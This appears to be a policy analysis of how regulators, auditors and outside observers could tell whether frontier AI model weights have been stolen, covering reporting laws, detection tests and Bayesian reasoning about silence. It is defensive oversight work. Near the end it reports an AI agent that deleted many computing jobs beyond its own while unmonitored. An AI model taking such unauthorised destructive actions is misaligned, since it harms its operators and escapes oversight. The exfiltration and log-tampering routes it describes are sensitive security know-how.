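A developer that has not signed the code has more room to argue that it need not report a theft with no known harm. In the European Commission's *Recital 115*, a passage explaining the purpose of the Act, the duty to report arises when the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident", and the developer could argue that such a theft is not one. Even a signatory might argue this, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident prevails over the code if the two conflict. The Commission seems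 unlikely to agree, since in November 2025 it published a reporting template that follows the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury | None |
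| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Deciding it has occurred, or having reason to believe so | Having reason to believe it has occurred | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
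| Is the report public? | No | No | No | No |
| Anonymised yearly summary | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 | Not required |

All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. The states' yearly summaries combine incidents and leave out names, and officials must also remove anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or trade secrets. A journalist might learn from a summary that an incident involving weights occurred, but probably not whose weights they were.

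### One theft under all four sets of rules

Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights on 1 February 2027 and the developer finds out on 1 October. The developer is large, operates in all three states and has signed the EU code. It doesn't know who has the copy and isn't aware of any harm from it.

The developer doesn't have to report this theft to California, New York or Illinois, because it is not a critical safety incident. All three states have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death, but the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents.

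The EU's AI Office should have an initial report by 6 October, giving the approximate dates, the chain of events as far as the developer knew it, any resulting harm and the developer's response. The developer would have to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code counts an incident as resolved once the developer has corrected the harm "if possible" and dealt with the risks, so the developer could finish reporting while the thief still had the weights.

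Suppose that on 10 December the developer learns that someone used the stolen copy to attack a hospital and that a patient was injured. The developer would have to report this to New York and Illinois by 13 December and to California by 25 December. But to learn this, it would first have to connect the attack to its own stolen model, which would be hard.

The public would have no right to see any of these reports. The developer could still choose to announce the theft, and other laws, such as US rules on telling investors about serious cyberattacks, might require it to. All three state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer that knew of the theft might break that rule by claiming that nobody had ever taken its weights, but not by staying silent.

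An employee could also alert the state. The Illinois Act protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety from a catastrophic risk and have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. They can report it before anyone is injured, and their reports are also confidential.

### When the developer has noticed nothing

In all of these regimes, the deadline depends on what the developer knows. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, describes the European duty as "to report what is known". The developer in the example knew nothing from February to September, so it owed nobody a report during that time. A regulator relying on reports could not have told it apart from a developer whose weights were safe.

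A developer that monitors more closely finds more incidents it has to report, while one that barely monitors can comply because it doesn't know about its incidents. Requiring a report once a developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred helps only where staff have seen the facts. Even then, staff may dismiss a real warning, as OpenAI's did in June 2026, and a company and a regulator could disagree for months about when the facts were enough to support that belief.

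The EU code partly closes this gap. Signatories must run software that detects intruders, keep a team to respond to its alerts, and set up alarms for weights being copied to devices the company doesn't manage. They must also look for signs of incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. A signatory that could not notice a theft might therefore be breaking the code even if it had no incident to report. The code also calls for developers to keep track of relevant information before any incident, since evidence "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they become aware of one.

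The code sets a modest target for these defences, which must protect against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. RAND describes a crime syndicate, its category OC3, in almost the same terms. The code also mentions "other expected threat actors", so a developer that expects a state to attack should plan for it, but the code sets no minimum level of protection against states.

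The US laws leave more to the developer, because they don't specify how to protect unreleased weights. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they protect these weights from unauthorised transfer, and in all three states they must follow it.

### Finding every copy and everyone who can reach it

An examiner with access to the developer's systems can ask whether the developer would have noticed a theft. It makes sense to start with a list of every copy of the weights, because the developer can't monitor a copy it has forgotten. The code requires signatories to keep a secure register of all devices and locations where they store the weights.

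The examiner should check the register against other records. Cloud bills, equipment inventories and backup schedules may show storage that the register leaves out. A search for very large files can find renamed copies, and quantised copies whose hashes no longer match. The examiner should also ask partners who host the model to list their copies.

If there are too many machines to search, the examiner can check a random sample:

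chance of finding an unlisted copy = 1 − (1 − share of machines with one)^(machines checked)

Checking a sample of machines can show that a company is careless with copies, but it will probably miss a single copy that matters. If 1 per cent of 10,000 machines held an unlisted copy, checking 300 machines at random would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If only one machine did, the same check would find it 3 per cent of the time.

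The examiner next checks who can reach each copy. Besides the staff who work with the weights, administrators may be able to give themselves access, and automated accounts that no one thinks of as users may have it too. The examiner can compare the accounts that have permission with the ones that have used it in the past few months, because access that an account never needed adds risk without benefit. The examiner can also try to open the weights from an ordinary employee's account to test whether the list of permissions matches actual access.

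The code requires developers to review this access at least every six months, so someone who changes jobs the day after a review could keep access for nearly half a year. In the example, the developer should have done at least one review between the theft and its discovery, and the examiner could ask for the results.

### Logs and the fastest way out

The examiner needs to know how far back the logs go and who could change them. The examiner should ask for the oldest surviving record rather than the company's retention policy, because the two may differ. If the developer in the example kept logs for only 90 days, it would have deleted its records of the February theft by early May.

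The code's five-year retention rule might not cover routine records of who opened a file. The rule applies to relevant information that a developer gathers for incident reporting, and these records look irrelevant until someone discovers a theft.

Anyone who can both read the weights and edit the logs could steal the weights and remove the evidence. The examiner should look for people and accounts with both powers, including administrators of the logging system. The examiner can also run a simple test by having an authorised employee open a weight file at a time only the two of them know. If the log has no record of this the next day, it is incomplete. If the record is there the next day but missing a month later, someone or something is deleting records too early.

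The examiner then turns to limits on outgoing data. Developers can describe a strict limit and still have exceptions for backups, new data centres or partners. What matters is the fastest route that a copy could take:

shortest time to remove the weights = size of the weights ÷ highest rate allowed on any route

Suppose a developer limits most servers to sending 5 GB a day but lets its backup system send 1 TB a day. A terabyte of weights would take 200 days to leave through one of the servers but only one day through the backup system. An examiner who looked only at the servers would overestimate the time needed by a factor of 200. The settings on the machines are better evidence of the limits than a network diagram, which may be out of date.

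### Exercises with a dummy file

The most direct check is to let authorised testers try to steal a dummy file. The developer gives the file the same size and format as the weights and puts it in the same kind of storage. The staff who watch for intruders don't know when the testers will try.

The dummy file should contain random numbers, because ordinary compression would shrink a file of zeros to almost nothing and make it too easy to steal. The examiner should record how staff noticed the attempt and whether the file had already left by then. An alarm that goes off a week after the file has left doesn't protect the weights, but the developer would know about the theft and might have to report it.

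Suppose the developer detects all ten of ten attempts. If it really misses a share m of such attempts, and they are independent, then:

chance of detecting all n attempts = (1 − m)^n

With a true miss rate of 26 per cent, a developer would still detect ten out of ten about 5 per cent of the time. The result therefore rules out miss rates above about 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, but not lower ones. For any perfect score, the limit is:

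highest miss rate not ruled out = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all detected | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The true miss rate may be much lower than these limits. A developer that misses 5 per cent of attempts would catch all ten in ten exercises about 60 per cent of the time, and one that misses 10 per cent would do so about 35 per cent of the time, so ten exercises can hardly distinguish the two. If a developer misses one of the ten, miss rates of up to 39 per cent remain plausible.

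Developers need to count each kind of attempt separately. Ten exercises might include two attempts by each of five routes: the network, a stolen password, a portable drive, a backup and a partner. A developer that detected all ten would have only two detections out of two on each route, so its miss rate on any one route could still be as high as 78 per cent. Running all ten through the network would give a better estimate for that route but no estimate for the other four.

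The examiner also needs the full list of exercises, preferably from a plan the developer wrote beforehand. A developer that ran 40 exercises, missed 30 and showed the examiner only the other 10 would appear to have a perfect record. If the developer fixed a weakness partway through, the earlier results are for a system that has since changed.

These figures apply only to attackers like the testers. A team that matches the code's description of an outside group has about a tenth of the people and budget of RAND's standard state operation. Testers usually can't bribe staff, threaten them or tamper with chips on their way to the data centre, and they may not have a supply of unknown software flaws. Even if the developer detects all ten of ten test attacks, that result sets no upper limit on how often it would miss an attacker with these capabilities.

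### What the Illinois audits would allow

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

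The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, which include the protection of unreleased weights, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which should cover the register of copies, the list of people with access, the rules for keeping logs, the limits on outgoing data and the results of past exercises. But a framework can be vague. If the developer has not promised in it to keep logs for a year, an auditor may criticise the omission but cannot call it a breach.

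The word "materials" also suggests documents more than live systems. The Act doesn't expressly allow the auditor to search machines or run an exercise, though a developer could agree to both. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, which would make long logs harder to compare. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but need not have worked with experts in catching intruders.

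The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Even the state receives a redacted version. But the report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. If the developer doesn't redact that part, outsiders can see whether the auditor tested anything or only read the company's policies.

### What the European Commission could do

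The Commission's powers go further, but it doesn't have to use them every year. It can first demand information, and developers that give incomplete or misleading answers risk a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission should be able to obtain registers, access lists, log settings and traffic limits this way. Signatories of the code must also send the AI Office any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

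If the information a developer provides is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks across the EU, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

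| Check | Illinois auditor | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| List of copies | Can read it; no express power to search machines | Can demand it and inspect hosting systems |
| Who has access | Can read the list | Can demand the list and use employee-level access |
| Logs | Can read them, perhaps without making copies | Can demand them and inspect hosting systems |
| Limits on outgoing data | Can read the settings | Can demand the settings and inspect hosting systems |
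| Exercises | Can read past results | Can read past results; might be able to run its own |

The main weakness of the Commission's power is that it covers evaluations of a model, not inspections of a whole company. A forgotten copy on a researcher's computer or in a backup might not count as part of the infrastructure that hosts the model. The rules also don't mention attempts to get a dummy file out of a developer's network. The Commission could argue that employee-level access allows its experts to try this, particularly if they were investigating the risk of theft. A developer could object that this tests its network rather than its model.

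To keep an evaluation confidential, the Commission can require a developer to turn off logging that would record its access, which could make a later theft investigation harder. If the evaluation involved the weights, the developer's records would have a gap, and an investigator would need the Commission's records to tell the Commission's experts from an intruder.

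## How much the absence of any sign tells

An outside observer usually has no suspect model to test, no incident report to read and no right to examine the developer's systems. All they know is that nobody has announced a theft. That should reassure them only to the extent that they would have heard about a theft if one had happened.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this precise. Silence is evidence against a theft only so far as a theft would have made noise. If p is the chance of a weight compromise before the observer considers the silence, and d is the chance that a compromise would have become public, then:

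chance of compromise given silence = p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

All the inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

### Public leaks and covert thefts

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has taken a copy of a developer's weights. Of 1,000 such developers, about 100 would have had their weights copied and 900 would not.

If the people who take the weights behave like those who leaked LLaMA and miqu, the public might hear about 95 of the 100 compromised developers. A developer with no reported compromise would then be either one of the other 5 or one of the 900 that were not compromised. The chance that it has been compromised is therefore 5 in 905, or about 0.6 per cent.

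If states steal the weights and keep their copies secret, the public might notice only 5 per cent of the time. There would then be no news about 95 of the 100 compromises, and the chance of a compromise when there is no news would be 95 in 995, or about 9.5 per cent, barely lower than the initial 10 per cent.

An observer who doesn't know whether to expect a public leak or a covert theft can split the original 10 per cent chance of a compromise between them. With 5 per cent for each, the absence of any sign lowers the total to 5.3 per cent, and covert theft accounts for 95 per cent of that. The observer can be fairly sure that the weights are not circulating openly but still knows little about whether a state has a copy.

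These calculations assume that nobody spreads false reports about developers whose weights are safe. If convincing hoaxes affected 5 per cent of those developers, an observer could learn nothing about covert theft from silence, because safe and compromised developers would be equally likely to stay out of the news.

### The developer's word

A developer can see more than the public can, so its statement that it knows of no theft may add evidence. The table assumes that this statement is honest. It again starts from 10 per cent and leaves out the public silence, which hardly matters when the thief is careful.

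| Chance that the developer would have noticed | Chance of compromise after its statement |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 9.1% |
| Half | 5.3% |
| Nine in ten | 1.1% |

Including the public silence would lower the middle figure only to about 5.0 per cent, even if the two pieces of evidence were independent. They overlap, because one way a theft becomes public is that the developer discovers it.

A developer's silence is less reassuring, because the developer might have found a theft and not disclosed it. If it would notice half of all thefts and announce half of those, its silence lowers a 10 per cent probability of theft only to 7.7 per cent.

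A record of admitting mistakes makes a developer easier to believe. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's August report had moderately reassured him, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". But candour only makes a developer more likely to report what it knows, and doesn't help it notice a theft.

### Would the developer have noticed?

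Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives some reason to think the company might detect a theft of its weights. Anthropic limits outgoing data and uses a central system to search its logs for unusual patterns.

Anthropic still doesn't intend these protections to stop sophisticated insiders, state programmes that specifically target it, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A company can sometimes detect an attacker it can't stop, but it has little basis for assuming it would. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that in the next report Anthropic listed ten security controls and redacted its caveats on six, without saying which six.

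Two other episodes suggest caution about the nine-in-ten figure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and used models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. This incident may be the unauthorised access to Mythos that Bloomberg reported that month.

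The second episode resembled OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

Neither episode involved stolen weights, and Anthropic probably watches its weights more closely than contractors' accounts or test transcripts, so both episodes are only indirect evidence. Results from detection exercises would be a much better basis for the estimate.

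### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies both the starting estimate and the chance that the observer would have heard about a compromise.

| Chance of compromise beforehand | After silence, if 5% would be noticed | If 50% would be noticed | If 95% would be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 4.8% |

When a thief is hard to notice, seeing no sign of theft barely changes the estimated probability that the weights were stolen. Two analysts who start at 1 per cent and 50 per cent will still disagree about as much after years without a sign.

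Better detection makes the most difference when detection is already good. With a starting estimate of 10 per cent, raising the chance of noticing from 5 to 14 per cent lowers the estimate after finding no sign from 9.5 to 8.7 per cent. Raising the chance of noticing by the same nine points, from 90 to 99 per cent, lowers that estimate from 1.1 to 0.1 per cent, about a tenth of what it was.

Silence also becomes stronger evidence against theft as time passes. If a hidden theft has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light each year, it has a 41 per cent chance of doing so within five years. Five years of silence would then reduce an estimated 10 per cent probability that the weights were stolen to 6.2 per cent. Silence about a model finished last month is almost no evidence against theft.

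The starting estimate depends on how much a state wants the weights and how hard they are to get. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, argued that advanced states can break into almost any target. But each time they use an unknown software flaw, they risk someone finding and fixing it, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars. They therefore have to choose their targets carefully, although he expects leading AI companies to be high on the list.

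Distillation may make theft less necessary. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has improved its model by distilling a US one, other Chinese developers can distil the improved model. Several companies could catch up this way without any of them having the US model's weights. But Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as developers block distillation and check their customers more strictly, according to the commentary on its August report.

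### Why known leaks are a poor guide

Known cases come only from the compromises that outsiders could see, so they are weak evidence about the ones that outsiders couldn't. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Suppose ten public leaks and ten covert thefts happen, and each leak has a 95% chance of being noticed while each theft has a 5% chance. On average, the public learns of 9.5 leaks and 0.5 thefts. Anyone who counted only the known cases would think leaks were 19 times as common as thefts, although the numbers were equal.

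Having no known covert thefts doesn't put a useful limit on their number either. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of coming to light, then:

chance that none comes to light = 0.95^(number of thefts)

With ten thefts, this is 60 per cent. It takes 59 thefts to bring it below 5 per cent.

Ladish said that most of the names on leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency had never appeared in public disclosures, and concluded that most attacks by states are never detected. This is some evidence, but a name on a target list doesn't prove that the agency got in, and an undisclosed attack may still have been detected. Better evidence comes from the experts RAND consulted, many of whom knew of state attacks that had never become public.

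How a thief uses stolen material also affects what outsiders see. One of Ladish's examples is China's theft of designs for the F-35 fighter, which he says helped it build a similar aircraft. Foreign analysts can photograph an aircraft when it flies and compare it with the original, but a stolen model can stay in a guarded building, out of their sight.

The same bias affects known break-ins. In July 2026, Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The public knows about it because the firm wanted to demonstrate the weakness, but a foreign intelligence service that used the same route would have had no reason to tell anyone.

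### Whether it has already happened

People who warn about stolen weights mostly argue that a theft is possible, and few say outright that one has happened. David Lindner, a security executive, came close when he said China had already breached Mythos, but he offered no evidence that anyone had copied the weights.

Some officials and campaigners have accused China or other states of theft without specifying weights. Anthropic, in its position statement on open-weight models, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI". *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a US advocacy group, lists "directly stealing American AI technology" separately from distillation. Either phrase could cover weights, but it could equally mean code, chip designs or research documents. There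 are known cases of document theft, such as that of a Chinese engineer, mentioned by Thiergart, who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

The White House memo of April 2026 is more specific about methods. Axios reported that it accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), both of which work through a developer's ordinary service. The advisory that Townsend covered in September was also about distillation. Neither accusation implies that the government knows of a weight theft, though it might well not mention one it knew about.

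Others argue from weak security. Brianna Rosen, who once served on the US National Security Council and has since examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, said that the two were "not even fully" at RAND's SL3, according to Mehta. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said AI companies should have to do much more. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, cited the Hacktron break-in and argued that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets. All three described how exposed the companies are. Harjas warned of a future theft, as did The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, which refers to "any future stolen models".

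The doubters have little direct evidence either. Anthropic disputed how the ratings were described because, as Faisal reported, RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precision of the ratings, but Anthropic concedes the main point about states in its own reports. Better security than RAND supposed would make a theft less likely, but it would not show that none had happened.

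Part of the disagreement may be about what "already stolen" means. If five leading developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of having lost their weights to a state, the chance that at least one had would be 41 per cent. At 15 per cent each, it would be 56 per cent. Raising each estimate by five points therefore changes the answer from "probably not" to "probably", and no public evidence is precise enough to settle a difference that small. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a state that could break into one developer might use similar methods on the others. That would make it more likely that a state had either several models or none.

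On the public evidence, a confident answer in either direction is unjustified.

### How to read a denial

The exact wording of a denial matters, because similar statements can rule out very different things.

| Statement | What it rules out, if true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We know of no theft" | A theft the developer knows about | A theft nobody noticed |
| "We found no evidence of theft" | A theft that left clear traces where the developer looked | A theft that left no traces, or left them elsewhere |
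| "Nobody accessed the weights in this incident" | A theft during that incident | A theft at any other time |
| "Nobody has ever taken our weights" | Any theft | Nothing, but the developer can rarely know this |

The strength of a "no evidence" finding depends on the records available to check. For eleven months, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations it had kept. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 flagged conversations that were not part of deliberate safety testing. This is some evidence against misuse because the conversations still existed to be searched. If Anthropic had deleted them, it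 could have truthfully reported no evidence of misuse without checking anything.

In another incident in the same commentary, an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs at Anthropic. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nothing was monitoring it. People discovered the problem only because the jobs were gone. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so there would be no missing file to notice.

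Anthropic's statement about the contractors' access in April, that nobody had accessed any weights, is narrower and easier to believe. It fits the method, since the contractors used a key to send requests to the models. Amodei's remark in November that no security incident had caused the training delay is also narrow, and neither statement rules out a theft that Anthropic failed to notice.

Even a victim that has discovered an intrusion may not know what the intruders took. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that investigators of the SolarWinds case knew which networks the hackers had entered, and that the hackers had copied a great deal. The public still doesn't know exactly what they copied, partly because governments classify such details and companies often play down the damage. A developer that denies a theft could make its denial more useful by stating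 which copies of the weights it checked, how far back its logs went and how often its staff caught testers trying to steal a dummy file.
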